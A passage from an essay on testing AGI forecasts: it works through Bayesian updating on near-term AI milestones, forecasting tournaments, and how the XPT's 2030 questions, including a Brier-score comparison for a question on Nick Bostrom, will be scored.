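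Another approach is to find nearer events that would help settle the distant question. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Suppose a reader thinks a group that expects AGI soon and a group that expects it late are equally likely to be right. The first group gives the software milestone an 80% chance by a certain date, and the second gives it 40%. If AI reaches the milestone by then, the reader's confidence in the first group should rise from 50% to 67%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 25%.

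Events on which the two sides disagree this much may be rare. Those that would separate Lifland and Erdil, such as large effects on the whole economy, might come only shortly before AGI. The losing side can also decide afterwards that the indicator was bad. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opponents choose the questions together and state in advance how far each result would change their minds. That makes it embarrassing to go back on what they said, but the indicators they chose may still not matter.

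Tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which Sarma and colleagues also favour, would produce outcomes quickly. If the same people forecast 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, organisers could measure how fast the link between early and later accuracy weakens with distance. But 24 months is still very short compared with the decades in most forecasts of general AI. A forecaster who extends current trends might win every tournament until those trends break. The winners might also hold the same range of views about 2050 as everyone else, as accurate forecasters in the XPT did about 2100.

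The XPT will provide a longer test when its next questions come due in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. Those questions cover the arrival of advanced AI, American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The institute plans to check how short-range accuracy relates to accuracy at five to eight years.

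One of the questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will differ by only 0.008. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, and the result will depend on one philosopher's opinion of what counts as AGI.
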